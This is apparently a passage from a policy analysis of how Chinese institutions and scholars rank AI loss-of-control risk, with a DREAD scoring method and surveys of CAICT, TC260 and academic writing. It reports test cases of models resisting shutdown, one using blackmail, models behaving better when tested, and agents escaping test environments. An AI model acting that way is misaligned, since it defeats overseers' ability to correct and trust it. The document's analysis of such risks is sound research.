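The group first reviewed 219 publications and drew up ten headings, including training, user interaction and regulation, so that it could describe each case in the same way. It then collected incidents from research, technical reports and the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI. Six language models, including DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, filled in a standard card for each incident. When the models' answers differed too much, three human experts reviewed the card independently, and two more settled any remaining disagreement.

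In a trial with 100 cases, this procedure scored 0.89 on a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.74 for people working alone. High agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because language models that learned from similar text may make the same mistake, and the human experts saw only the cards on which the models disagreed.

The 523 cards that passed the quality checks cover January 2021 to December 2024. About 40% describe American cases and 27% Chinese ones. The group sorted the cards into 28 types of risk, with 255 cases in the internal class and 268 in the application class.

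#### How DREAD works

To grade the risks, Jia and colleagues adapted DREAD, a scoring method whose name comes from five factors:

- damage, or how serious the harm is;
- reproducibility, or how reliably it happens again;
- exploitability, or how little skill it takes to cause it;
- affected users, or how many people it reaches;
- discoverability, or how easily someone can find the weakness.

The usual version gives the five factors equal weight. The group objected that equal weights can distort the result and that the total does not translate easily into a level of risk. Its experts therefore compared the factors in pairs, decided how much more important one was than another, and turned the answers into weights. Each factor gets a score from 1 to 9, and two formulas combine them:

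Impact = 0.6 × damage + 0.4 × affected users

Likelihood = 0.4 × reproducibility + 0.4 × exploitability + 0.2 × discoverability

A grid then converts the two results into a grade.

| Impact | Likelihood above 7 | Likelihood above 3, up to 7 | Likelihood 3 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 7 | High | High | Medium |
| Above 3, up to 7 | Medium | Medium | Low |
| 3 or below | Low | Low | Low |

The paper works through a case in which researchers asked a search engine's chatbot ten questions about each of 50 common prescription drugs. Only 54% of the 500 answers agreed with the scientific consensus, and experts judged that 22% could lead to serious harm or death. The group gave the case 9 for damage, 7 for reproducibility, 8 for exploitability, 9 for affected users and 6 for discoverability. These scores give an impact of 9 and a likelihood of 7.2, which makes the risk high.

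The grid gives more weight to severity than CAICT's scheme does. A harm with the greatest impact gets at least a medium grade, however unlikely it is, while a minor harm gets a low grade even if it happens constantly. CAICT ranked a frequent harm of relatively low severity above a rare and very severe one.

#### Where content and data fall

The map grades particular outcomes and does not put whole subjects in order. Of the 28 types, 26 have examples at all three levels, and only biased wording has no high-risk example. Four of them show the pattern:

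| Type of risk | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Serious errors in medicine, finance or law | Wrong technical parameters | Wrong historical dates |
| Personal data | Leaked biometric or medical records | Leaked income or spending habits | Leaked hobbies |
| Controlled information | Leaked defence or critical infrastructure information | Leaked data from restricted industries | Leaked basic technical specifications |
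| Poisoned training data | Illegal content and systematic distortion | Poor judgement in particular settings | Slightly worse output |

Data risks can therefore reach the top grade, but only when the data is sensitive enough. This suggests that CAICT's "medium" rating for chatbot leaks covers leaks of widely varying severity, since a leaked medical record and a leaked hobby would get very different grades in this paper. The paper is not entirely consistent, because its text says that leaks of private and sensitive information should be rated at least medium, while its table gives low-risk examples such as hobbies.

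The paper does not list content security as a separate type of attack, but uses it to help grade how serious some attacks are. Six of the 18 attack types get a high grade when they make a model produce illegal, non-compliant or sensitive material. For example, a trigger hidden in a model is a high risk if it releases prohibited content and a low risk if it causes slightly odd behaviour. This supports the view that content matters a great deal to Chinese risk assessors. It is weaker evidence about political content, because the paper does not separate forbidden political views from other illegal material, such as instructions for fraud.

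National security is also a measure of seriousness, most clearly in the high grade for leaks about defence and infrastructure. The AI divide is not one of the 28 types. The group lists it among the social effects to examine when coding a case, but a gap between countries is hard to record as an incident with a trigger and a victim.

The grades are meant to determine how much protection a system needs. Jia and colleagues want systems with high-risk uses in medicine and the courts to check their answers against authoritative sources as they produce them, while such checks could be optional for creative writing tools. The group also proposes a national platform that would offer companies content filtering, risk detection and compliance audits. These measures address mistakes and attacks, but they would give little protection against a capable model that worked around its own safeguards.

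### A harm with no past cases

Loss of control is not among the 28 types, although the definition of internal risks, which includes a model's "unexpected spontaneous behaviour" (非预期自发行为), could cover it. One type with a similar-sounding name, "exceeding the limits of its ability" (能力越界), covers a model that answers a question beyond its competence without admitting this, such as a chatbot giving confident but poor legal advice.

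The choice of cases partly explains the omission. Grouping past incidents can reveal only the kinds of harm that somebody has already recorded, and this collection stops at the end of 2024. The best-known experiments on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 came in 2025. The group tested its categories and found that they covered more than 85% of risks, but the test used seven real cases, so it could show only whether the categories fit known problems.

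DREAD itself fits loss of control badly because it assumes an attacker who has to find and exploit a weakness. It gives a hidden weakness a lower discoverability score, and therefore a lower likelihood, because an attacker is less likely to find it. But a deceptive model doesn't have to discover the behaviour it conceals, and the concealment makes it more dangerous. The reproducibility score has a similar problem. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, the harm will be hard to reproduce, which lowers the score again.

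Suppose, as a made-up example, that loss of control scores 9 for damage and 9 for affected users, but 1 each for reproducibility, exploitability and discoverability. Impact is then 9 and likelihood is 1, which makes the risk medium. If reproducibility and exploitability rise to 4 while discoverability stays at 1, likelihood rises to 3.4 and the risk becomes high. The method can therefore rate a harm that has never happened, but only if someone adds it by hand and guesses the scores without any help from the case collection.

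Jia and colleagues excluded catastrophic risks from their grading. They set the maximum score of 9 to mean the worst that language models could do within a "predictable and manageable" range. They argue that catastrophic risks combine extremely low probability with extremely high impact, and involve complicated chains of causes and deep uncertainty, so specialists should assess them in their particular setting, outside ordinary regulation. A diagram in the paper shows a larger grid with a catastrophic row, where even a rare catastrophe would be a medium risk and an occasional one a high risk, but the group did not use that row in its map.

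The separation is methodologically reasonable, because averaging guesses about human survival with scores for leaks of personal details such as hobbies would suggest false precision. But the group also justified its three grades by saying that current models operate in controlled environments and behave predictably. That claim was already doubtful when the group revised the paper in September 2025, and it is hard to reconcile with the escape from a test environment that TC260 described in 2026.

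Other Chinese researchers do carry out separate assessments of this kind. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Shanghai AI Laboratory assess the frontier risks of advanced models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. A specialised assessment can cover loss of control in much more detail than a general risk map, but the more it concentrates on frontier risks, the less it can show about their importance relative to data leaks or forbidden content.

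### CAICT's evidence in January 2026

CAICT did not repeat its four priority levels in its January 2026 governance report, which it also calls a "blue book". The report describes challenges that industry faces. Its section on current models reports that OpenAI's o3 refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests, even after an explicit instruction to allow it, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail to make testers call off a shutdown in 84% of trials.

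CAICT took both figures from outside sources. For o3, it cites Palisade Research, which ran the experiments and also found resistance in OpenAI's o4-mini and Codex-mini. For Claude, it cites an article in the trade publication Campus Technology rather than a report by Anthropic, and it says little about the conditions behind the figure. CAICT also introduces the o3 result as an example of sabotage in "a large number of tests" (大量测试), which overstates a result of 7 in 100.

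One percentage is how often a model refused to shut down when instructed, and the other is how often a model resorted to blackmail in a scenario where it faced shutdown, so comparing them does not show that Claude was 12 times as dangerous as o3. Neither figure is the probability that people will lose control of a system in everyday use, so a scorer could not simply enter either one as the likelihood in CAICT's November scheme.

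The tests are still relevant to that scheme, because high-priority risks must already be present in current systems. They suggest that the behaviour occurs, at least in experiments, but not that it has had serious consequences. A model that disables a shutdown script in a laboratory may harm nobody. A scorer who considers only the damage done in the test may therefore rate the risk as less urgent than one who considers what the same behaviour might do in a power station.

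CAICT also cites research in which reasoning models and agents with memory behaved more safely during tests than in real settings. If this is widespread, tests may underestimate how often models behave badly in real use. Some of CAICT's other evidence is much weaker. A slide version of the report, which ChinAI discusses, includes a chess game from February 2025 in which DeepSeek persuaded ChatGPT that the rules had changed, made illegal moves and won. The game is a memorable example of deception but does not show how common such deception is.

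#### Priorities by date

The January report's closing section on the future still gives a rough order of priorities. For the short and medium term, CAICT calls the origin and authenticity of content a "safety focus" (安全焦点) and explainable AI a "governance priority" (治理重点). It also wants better management systems and safety tests for particular industries. It discusses AI that exceeds human intelligence, which might become self-aware and might not share people's basic interests, only when it turns to the distant future.

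This timetable agrees with the low near-term likelihood that CAICT gave loss of control two months earlier. It also puts content first, though mainly fake news and mass-produced malicious material. The proposed remedy is a hidden mark that lets investigators trace a text or picture to its creator and the model that generated it. Tracing material is a different task from keeping political material out of a chatbot's answers, so this passage only partly supports the idea that ideological content comes first.

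CAICT treats shutdown refusal as a current challenge but superhuman AI as a distant danger. These positions are compatible if the refusals are early signs of a problem that becomes catastrophic only in much more capable systems. CAICT does not explain how much more capable a model would have to be, or what evidence would move the danger from the distant future to the medium term.

The report also casts doubt on the likelihood variable in the November scheme. In its discussion of companies that use AI, CAICT says it is hard to calculate the probability of events such as job losses or the use of AI for biological and chemical weapons. The probability of loss of control is at least as hard to calculate, because there is no long record of similar events. The November report's "low" likelihood is therefore best understood as expert judgement, and other experts could reasonably disagree.

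In its January report, CAICT leaves more of the decision to companies. It tells developers to set their own criteria for how much risk they will accept, and gives OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as an example. The framework uses four risk levels and, according to CAICT, allows deployment only at medium or below. The report also describes a scheme for banks and other financial firms, which grades an AI system by its autonomy and its possible effects on customers' money, the firm's money and the market. Like TC260's grading system, the scheme grades uses of AI and does not compare loss of control with other risks.

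### The ranking after the agent incidents of 2026

CAICT published its two reports before the agent incidents of mid-2026, such as the July intrusion at Hugging Face, and the Guangzhou group finished revising its paper in September 2025, so none of the three reflects those incidents. TC260's September framework came after them but gives its risks no scores or priority levels, so it can't be used to determine whether loss of control should still rank below data leaks.

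In the worked example, a likelihood of 2 out of 5 for loss of control is harder to defend now that agents have entered real systems during tests. Maturity has also changed, since companies now sell agents for ordinary work. Adding one point each to likelihood and maturity would put loss of control ahead of the data leak, even under the multiplication rule.

CAICT could keep its "medium-low" rating by continuing to apply it only to AGI, but it would then need a separate entry for present-day agents that escape their operators' control. Under its own criteria, that entry could be high priority if CAICT judged such escapes likely to recur and their consequences serious.

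## Loss of control in think-tank and academic writing

CAICT ranked loss of control below data leaks because it considered the danger remote. Some Chinese scholars think even a remote danger needs action now, since nobody could undo the damage. Others think that warnings of catastrophe lead to bad rules, draw attention away from present harms or help American hawks. The two groups often mean different events by "loss of control", so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

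### Planning for the worst case

Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, makes the most radical argument for ranking loss of control high. In *From Second-Order Prevention to Fourth-Order Avoidance* (2025), he uses the Chernobyl nuclear accident as a metaphor for an AI disaster. In his worst case, AI escapes human control, and human values, science and social order collapse together. He wants planners to treat this as a certainty, even if statisticians would give it a small probability.

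His rule removes likelihood from the ranking. In the worked example with CAICT's three variables, a data leak scored 32 and loss of control scored 20. If planners treat loss of control as certain, its likelihood rises from 2 to 5 and its score from 20 to 50. But the rule would raise the score of any other imaginable disaster in the same way, so it can't help a regulator choose between two of them.

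Weng traces the danger to two features of AI systems. First, they reach conclusions differently from people. A doctor may not understand why a system treats a rare symptom as decisive, and the system cannot explain the ethical trade-offs in its decision. Second, automated decisions are hard to reverse. A self-driving car can identify a pedestrian, calculate a path and brake within a tenth of a second, so it acts on a faulty sensor reading before anyone can step in.

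Neither feature requires misalignment. Weng cites earlier research on badly specified goals, but his own examples are mostly malfunctions, such as misread road signs and wrong diagnoses. Li Qiang's broad definition in Tsinghua CISS's glossary covers these malfunctions because it includes any system that fails to do what people intended. Weng's article is therefore weak evidence of Chinese concern about misaligned superintelligence.

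The safeguards are more concrete than the catastrophe. Weng proposes:

- a "safety threshold" for each system, the point up to which people can still control it, which developers adjust as the system and its surroundings change;
- a physical cut-off that works independently of the software, like a relay that trips an electrical circuit;
- monthly audits for models that write code by themselves, and a deposit for robots in proportion to the most damage they could do;
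- a simple offline version of the software that runs a city, so that water and power continue if the main system fails;
- a worldwide freeze on particular functions of similar systems when any region detects an extreme risk.

The cut-off and the offline version would limit the damage whatever the cause. Weng also wants an ethics module that the AI cannot bypass. This assumes a solution to the problem TC260 described in 2026, when it reported models disabling their own shutdown programs. He seems to accept that his safeguards might fail, since he suggests as a last resort that a few people live entirely apart from AI so that it can never learn how they think. He takes this idea from the science fiction novel *The Three-Body Problem*.

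Weng ranks loss of control high, alongside slower dangers. He writes equally detailed rules for AI's electricity use, for job losses that could reshape society within a century, and for "ethical debts", such as biometric data that companies collect now and a future AI could decrypt and abuse.

His affiliation does not make this the Party School's position. The school's newspaper, *Study Times*, published an essay by the computer scientist Han Honggui on AI-driven cyberattacks. According to AI Safety in China, Han's proposals centre on using AI to improve defence.

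### Who could order a halt

In an essay on AI legislation summarised by AI Safety in China, Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), proposes a legal "safety valve". It would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Weng's global freeze is similar, but he does not say who would order it. Zhou cites leading scientists' warnings that misaligned superintelligent systems could threaten human survival, so he is much more clearly concerned with misalignment than Weng is.

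The safety valve is a small part of Zhou's argument, and it would come only after China passes a general AI law. He spends most of the essay criticising the existing rules as fragmented and badly coordinated. He rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later. He wants a law that promotes development, prevents risks and stops public bodies and companies from using AI to expand their power improperly. He also thinks regulation would give China more influence over global rules. Loss of control appears to be the gravest case he considers, but he wants lawmakers to deal with other problems first.

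The State Council has to know that a project is dangerous before it can suspend it. A model AI law that Zhou's group released in March 2025 could help. According to AI Safety in China, it would protect whistleblowers who report, for example, that someone has deliberately distorted a safety assessment. It would also require the government to change or abolish rules that hinder innovation. The draft has no legal force, and Zhou acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a general AI law now.

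A Chinese law also couldn't stop a project abroad. In *为人类共同福祉构建全球人工智能安全与治理体系* ("Building a global AI safety and governance system for the common well-being of humanity"), a report presented at the World Internet Conference in November 2025, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and colleagues propose how governments could act together. They argue that weak regulation in any one country can endanger all the others.

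Zeng and colleagues make four proposals for the gravest global risks. Governments would agree on the need to prevent loss of control, and many more countries would join in monitoring and testing frontier models. International rules would cover computing power, data and open-source algorithms. In an emergency, governments would jointly halt dangerous research, restrict flows of money and technology, and block deployment, on the model of the emergency committee that the World Health Organization convenes during outbreaks. Experts would handle routine risks in regular meetings, while risks that might affect whole societies would go to senior ministers or heads of government.

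They suggest a United Nations platform with some enforcement powers, but do not specify what evidence would trigger a halt. That omission matters because a halt would be expensive and rivals would suspect each other's motives. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy chief, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" centralised control of AI by international bodies, according to AI Safety in China. Narrower cooperation has better prospects. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS notes that the American and Chinese presidents agreed in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI.

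### What the World Internet Conference report means by 失控

Zeng and colleagues link greater danger to progress towards superintelligence, but their examples are failures of energy, transport and finance, and autonomous weapons that go out of control and lead states to misread an attack. They do not describe a model that deceives its testers or resists shutdown, and they mention alignment only briefly, as something that researchers do not yet understand well. Their report can still look like a warning about misaligned superintelligence because it refers to threats to "even" (甚至) human survival. AI Safety in China's summary of it mentions "loss of control scenarios as AI approaches superintelligence".

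Zeng and colleagues also address misuse in their proposal on loss of control. They call for limits on AI in nuclear, biological, chemical and missile settings, and for better tracing of the technology's end users. TC260's 2025 framework, which they cite, combined the two risks in the same way.

The paper states one priority, calling 安全 (safety or security) the "primary goal" (首要目标) of a global system. But it uses the word to cover fraud, deepfakes and biased recruitment software as well as threats to human survival. An appendix lists 25 recommendations. Ten concern safety, of which four deal with the gravest risks and one names loss of control. Another nine are about including poorer countries and narrowing the AI divide.

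The report's figures cover everyday harms. Recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, and over 60% involved matters such as digital security, privacy or accountability. Zeng and colleagues have no comparable figures for loss of control, so they base their case on how far the harm could spread and how poorly governments could respond. CAICT accepted that the harm could be severe but still ranked the risk low. Two CAICT employees are listed as contributors to the World Internet Conference report, which came out in the same month as CAICT's ranking.

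### Loss of control as a national security problem

Writers on national security usually discuss loss of control alongside a danger from another country. In late 2025, Li Yan, who directs research on technology and cybersecurity at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, warned of both in an interview about competition with the United States. According to AI Safety in China, she said that humans could lose control of advanced systems that learn for themselves, and that misjudgment between great powers could lead to a confrontation they could not stop. She noted that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had compared loss of control with pandemics.

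Li therefore places loss of control among the top two dangers, although the newsletter doesn't rank the two or mention a mechanism such as misaligned goals. Much of the interview is about American policy. Li says the United States has included "cognitive warfare" in its military planning since 2015, and that AI models with an ideological slant now make such operations subtler and extend their reach. A foreign model that spreads hostile political ideas because its operators want it to threatens the party's hold on public opinion, but this is not a loss of human control over AI.

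Li also describes American technology policy as containment, like earlier campaigns against the Soviet Union and Japan. She says China is responding with technological self-reliance, open trade and supervision of risks. Her argument combines regime security, technological security and loss of control, although propaganda, chip embargoes and models that don't follow instructions need quite different responses.

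State Security Minister Chen Yixin linked them even more loosely in April 2025, in a long essay on national security for *Qiushi*, the party's theoretical journal. The essay also covered terrorism, espionage and Taiwan. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, he used its one paragraph on technology to accuse advanced countries of maliciously blocking latecomers in AI, warn that new technologies could reshape civilisation, the balance of power and the way states govern society, and call for technology that is "safe, reliable and controllable". The newsletter thinks the slogan suggests concern about loss of control, but because it appears beside a complaint about foreign blockades, "controllable" could just as well mean technology that foreigners cannot cut off.

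#### Military AI

Military writers are more specific about how control could be lost. Ding and Jiang (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The impact of AI in American armaments on China–US strategic stability"), argue that the United States is letting AI spread from conventional to nuclear forces. They think this could tempt one side to strike first and cause a crisis to escalate. In this account, competition between states could cause people to lose control of the crisis even if every AI system obeyed its commanders.

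Ding and Jiang want global rules for military AI, but they also want China to strengthen its own AI-assisted military capability to defend itself. Someone who feared misalignment would hesitate over that advice, because it would let AI systems that people may not fully control operate more weapons. When writers treat loss of control as part of military security, they can end up recommending that a country acquire more AI instead of restraining it.

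In *超越二元论* ("Beyond dualism"), Qi (2025), an international relations specialist at Peking University, classifies risks by how serious they are and how easily people can identify them. High risks typically involve military use, critical infrastructure and sensitive data, while commercial and social uses carry lower risks. Qi does not use the term "loss of control" when he sets out these classes, but a misaligned model would presumably count as serious and hard to identify, since he associates low visibility with complex interactions and long-term, indirect effects. He also points out that states rate the same risk differently, so some are more willing than others to cooperate or take precautions.

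#### Existential risk above military security

Lu Chuanying of Tongji University in Shanghai wants national security planners to address loss of control without treating it only as a matter of rivalry. In February 2025 he argued in *People's Tribune*, a party journal, that existential risks and irreversible social harm from AI belong on the national security agenda. He discussed defects in the technology, misuse, and society's failure to respond in time, and warned against using opaque AI systems in nuclear command.

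Two months later, Lu compared the risks directly in a talk at Alibaba. AI Safety in China quotes him as saying that, beyond national and military security, "the more critical risk posed by AI is existential risk". This ranking is as explicit as CAICT's but in the opposite order. Lu also suggested a Chinese body to coordinate safety work between government, industry and researchers, possibly modelled on the American AI Safety Institute. He thought shared concern about alignment gave China and the United States a reason to cooperate, whereas Ding and Jiang regard American military AI as the source of the danger.

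### Against the nuclear analogy

Weng's Chernobyl metaphor is one of many comparisons between AI and nuclear technology. Su and Jia (2025) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University criticise such comparisons in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Crossing the trap of the nuclear analogy"). They are responding to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who wants limits on access to the most capable models; Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who looked to nuclear arms control for ways to prevent an AI arms race; and Guterres, who called for an AI agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

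Su and Jia accept that nuclear technology and AI can both change the balance of power. But they argue that the two resemble each other mainly because each was unusual in its own time, which has little to do with how either one works. Nuclear technology came out of secret laboratories, needs rare materials and has limited uses, whereas AI depends heavily on open research and becomes valuable by spreading into many kinds of work. Centralised control therefore suits nuclear technology better than AI.

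Su and Jia also argue that AI regulators face a different kind of ignorance from nuclear inspectors. A nuclear inspector knows what to look for, such as enriched uranium, but may not know where it is. With AI, they write, regulators and everyone else are in "shared ignorance" (共同无知), because nobody can accurately predict what the risks will be or where they will appear. They prefer a mixture of institutions that can test rules and change them quickly, and suggest that food safety is a better guide to regulating AI than nuclear inspection.

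#### How the analogy could do harm

According to Su and Jia, policy based on the nuclear analogy could do harm in several ways:

- secrecy would slow innovation and keep AI from poorer countries, widening the AI divide;
- governments might put so much money into AI that they miss the next important technology;
- countries that are behind might rush to develop AI before rules like those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty shut them out.

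Their argument about foreign interests concerns the Cold War version of the analogy. They write that some people sincerely misread history, but that American hawks deliberately promote the comparison to mobilise voters and harden policy towards China. As an example of Cold War thinking, they cite a January 2025 American rule that restricted exports of advanced chips and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). They do not accuse Bengio or other worried scientists of serving American interests.

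Su and Jia also want experts to separate short-term from long-term risks when they speak to the public, so that talk of "superintelligence" and doomsday does not draw attention away from more immediate problems. They cite an article co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also helped lead the World Internet Conference report, so a person can evidently take extreme risk seriously and still worry that it will distract from other problems.

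Most of this is an objection to an international halt as a remedy. If AI spreads easily, a halt will be hard to enforce, because a government cannot recall every copy of an open model. That is a serious problem for Weng's global freeze and Zeng's emergency mechanism, but it doesn't make loss of control less likely or less severe. "Shared ignorance" is as much a reason to doubt confident reassurance as confident alarm. Zeng and colleagues themselves warn against simply copying nuclear or other existing systems, so the two sides are quite close on this point.

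One of Su and Jia's premises is also outdated. In 2025 they could write that AI had not yet had a major crisis and that public fear came from experts' messages rather than a real disaster. The agent incidents of mid-2026 were not on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis, but they gave the public a reason to worry beyond expert opinion.

### Present harms and "risk anxiety"

*中國人工智能立法* (2026) ("AI legislation in China"), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, gives the most direct version of the objection that distant dangers distort present policy. It defines loss of control broadly, as AI weakening people's autonomy or even coming to dominate them. It objects that people lump this together with discrimination, privacy violations, unclear liability and job losses, as if all were happening at once, and then demand early, strict and comprehensive regulation.

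On this view, such "risk anxiety" (風險焦慮) makes lawmakers overlook how much AI systems differ in maturity, ability and use. A law organised around a list of risks might place the same burden on a translation tool and an agent that moves money. The author blames many of the risks on a mismatch between 能 (ability) and 智 (intelligence or wisdom), the two characters in the Chinese word for intelligence, and wants the law to match both to the task. This would still allow strict rules for a very capable system with poor judgement. Zhou's safety valve would also partly answer the objection, because it applies only to specific technologies under strict conditions.

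Other scholars treat loss of control as less central and focus on AI's effects on society. Chen Yun (2025), in *AI 时代的数智治理* ("Digital governance in the AI age"), wants to get beyond both technological utopias and doomsday stories, and is concerned with alienation, shocks to employment and "techno-feudalism". Chen thinks AI could turn people into appendages of machines, as happened to nineteenth-century factory workers. People would then lose control over their own lives even though the machines worked perfectly well.

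*生成式人工智能的智慧监管* ("Smart regulation of generative AI"), by Zhang and Zhang (2025) of CASS, sorts the risks of generative AI into five layers: inputs, technology, content, industry and development. Content has its own layer, but loss of control does not. Zhang Shuhua heads the academy's political science institute and Zhou works at its law institute, so colleagues in the same academy rank the risks differently.

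The engineer Wu Hequan calls for human control of AI without predicting superintelligence. In China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026), he bases his discussion of how to reduce the risks of AI agents on the weaknesses of their underlying models, which calculate probable answers and lack genuine perception. A regulator who shares his view could want agents closely supervised because they make mistakes, without expecting them to seek power.

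### Texts with foreign co-authors

The World Internet Conference report is the only one of the main texts with a foreign co-author. If foreign co-authors led Chinese scholars to write more about loss of control, this report should cover it more than the others do.

| Text | Foreign co-authors | What people lose control of | Main cause | Placed beside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | One of two leaders, plus contributors | Infrastructure, weapons, advanced AI | Technical failure, misuse and state rivalry | Fraud, deepfakes, the AI divide |
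| Weng | None | Automated systems in general | Opaque, irreversible decisions | Energy use, ethical debts, jobs |
| Zhou | None | Superintelligent systems | Misalignment | Fragmented rules, abuse of power |
| Li Yan | None | Self-learning systems | Not stated | Great-power misjudgment, cognitive warfare |
| Lu | None | AI that threatens human existence | Defects, misuse, slow social response | National and military security |
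| Su and Jia | None | No separate definition | Uncertainty about the technology | Open innovation, relations with the United States |
| *中國人工智能立法* | None | AI that dominates people | Mismatch of ability and intelligence | Discrimination, privacy, liability, jobs |

The report covers emergency cooperation in more detail than the other texts. But Zhou describes misalignment more clearly and Lu ranks existential risk more explicitly, both without foreign co-authors. Comparing one report with six other texts could not establish a general difference in any case.

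It is also less foreign than its two leaders make it appear. About a dozen people from institutions abroad contributed, including Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton and Anna Abramova of a Moscow university, but all the listed drafters have Chinese names. The passage on loss of control recommends principles for trustworthy AI that Zeng and colleagues credit elsewhere to Chinese policy documents, so its wording may come more from TC260 than from Cambridge.

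Comparing texts by the same person avoids some of these problems. Two interviews show that Zeng was willing to speak about AI risk without a foreign co-author. In Shen Qiusha's 2023 interview for the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Daily*, he explained why he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful models. He said the challenge from AI might be more urgent than climate change, and that six months would not be enough to prepare. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), a People's Daily commentator interviewed him about why safety should come first in work on superintelligence.

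Zhou's writing also goes against the expected pattern. His Chinese essay mentions misaligned superintelligence. The article he wrote with other Chinese experts for the American journal *Science* mentions "extreme risks", but these come from misuse of open models, according to AI Safety in China. Some of his co-authors were from Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the difference may reflect their interests as much as the journal's foreign readership.

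Yang Qingfeng and colleagues at Fudan University (2026) put superintelligence in the title of *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Changing risks and ethical responses in the age of superintelligence"). Only one of their eleven advisers, a professor at Manchester, works outside China. Two of the others, Duan Weiwen and Liu Yongmou, had contributed to the World Internet Conference report. Because the same few scholars were involved in several of these publications, the publications are not independent evidence for a high ranking of loss of control.

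Foreign ideas also reach Chinese authors by other routes. Lu's three kinds of risk resemble those in the International AI Safety Report, and he took part in unofficial talks with American think tanks. Tsinghua CISS has held 14 rounds of such talks with the Brookings Institution since 2019. A Chinese author writing alone may therefore describe a danger first discussed in these meetings. The sample is also biased, because Zhou's and Li's arguments reached English readers through a newsletter that selects texts on frontier risks and is less likely to feature scholars who never mention them.

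A fairer comparison would take every article on AI risk from a fixed set of Chinese journals over a year and compare those with and without foreign co-authors. It would also have to compare articles on the same subject, because scholars who write together across borders tend to choose dangers that both countries recognise. For example, a joint proposal to the United Nations is poorly suited to discussing Chinese political censorship.

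The World Internet Conference report by Zeng and colleagues covers deepfakes, election interference and forged statements attributed to political figures, but mentions ideology only as an obstacle to cooperation between states. TC260's framework, by contrast, treats threats to ideological security as a risk of AI. Working with foreigners may therefore have changed which other risks the report covers more than how much space it gives to loss of control.

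## The AI divide and the balance between development and security

The World Internet Conference report has five pages on safety, followed by four on poorer countries' access to AI and their say in its rules. Only two of the safety pages deal with the most serious global risks, the category in which Zeng Yi and colleagues place loss of control. A list of technical hazards would leave out access, as well as another common Chinese concern, that too much caution is itself dangerous. That concern makes precautions against loss of control seem harder to justify.

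### Fudan University's six gaps

Fudan University's report on unequal access, *全球人工智能治理趋势* ("Trends in global AI governance"), came out in July 2026 for a forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Yao Xu, who led the project, and the team write that safety is still a "bottom line" (底线) that countries must hold, but they see capacity building, industrial use and wider access becoming more prominent on the international agenda. They are partly describing world politics, since they also say that the United States and some other Western countries have turned from preventing loss of control to competing over AI.

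The team divides the AI divide into six gaps:

| Gap | Evidence or example |
|---|---|
| Computing power | North America, Europe and Asia had 484 of the 500 leading supercomputers in November 2025 |
| Data | In 2023, 93% of people in high-income countries were online, against 27% in low-income countries |
| Algorithms | In 2024, American institutions released 40 notable models, Chinese ones 15 and European ones three |
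| Tokens | The same request can cost several times as much in a less common language |
| Applications | Manufacturers in Malaysia and Vietnam lack skilled workers, finance and good infrastructure |
| Ecosystem | About a third of Africa's new computer science graduates go to work in developed countries |

The token gap is the least familiar. AI companies charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. A common English word usually takes one token. A model developed with little Thai, Swahili or Amharic text may split a word with the same meaning into several tokens, sometimes more than ten. A Kenyan company that writes in Swahili would pay more than an English-speaking competitor for the same answer. The team blames Western services for this, but a Chinese model trained on little Swahili could have the same problem.

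Yao's team counts China as part of the Global South, although it ranks second in the world for new models in the figures. The supercomputer count doesn't show China's position separately because it groups China with both Japan and Laos under "Asia".

The Fudan team treats rivalry between large states as a governance problem of its own, with American export controls as the main example. TC260 has listed such controls as a threat to China's supply chain since 2024, but the Fudan team also stresses the harm to third countries. If American and Chinese systems follow different standards, a smaller country may have to choose between them. Its data formats, contracts and compliance rules then develop around that choice, which makes switching later expensive.

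Yao's team proposes narrowing the gaps by shifting cooperation from selling technology to building local abilities. Richer and poorer countries could jointly fund regional computing centres, or advanced countries could provide remote computing power and free basic models. The team also calls for long-term training, help with drafting laws, models for neglected languages, and agreements that give countries a share of the value of the data they supply.

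The list also includes safety testing. The team argues that poorer countries bear more of the harm from AI because they have fewer means of detecting deepfakes, data leaks and cyberattacks. It proposes shared testing tools, joint research, warnings about new threats, and tools designed for local needs, such as detecting AI-generated disinformation during elections. Good testers would also help a country notice when an AI agent exceeds its permissions, but the team does not mention this among the benefits.

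### Space for the divide and for loss of control

About 45% of the report (22 of 49 pages) covers the AI divide and the cooperation meant to narrow it. Roughly 8% (about four pages) covers loss of control, including some discussion of whether AI might become conscious.

The comparison exaggerates the difference in concern. Describing the divide itself also takes about four pages. Most of the rest covers obstacles, remedies and China's role, including seven pages on Chinese projects abroad. Existing data centres and training courses are easy to write about at length, and nobody has a comparable list of projects that prevented loss of control.

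Loss of control comes first in the part on risks. It also comes first among the "intolerable" risks for which the team wants international red lines, ahead of mistakes by autonomous weapons and AI attacks on critical infrastructure. But on the same page, the team advises governments to lower their expectations and seek early agreement on disinformation, cyberattacks and misuse of models, a list that does not include loss of control.

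The four pages on loss of control are uneven. They open with Anthropic's Mythos, which found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities in its first month of closed testing. That shows how much damage malicious users could do with the model, but not that people had lost control of it.

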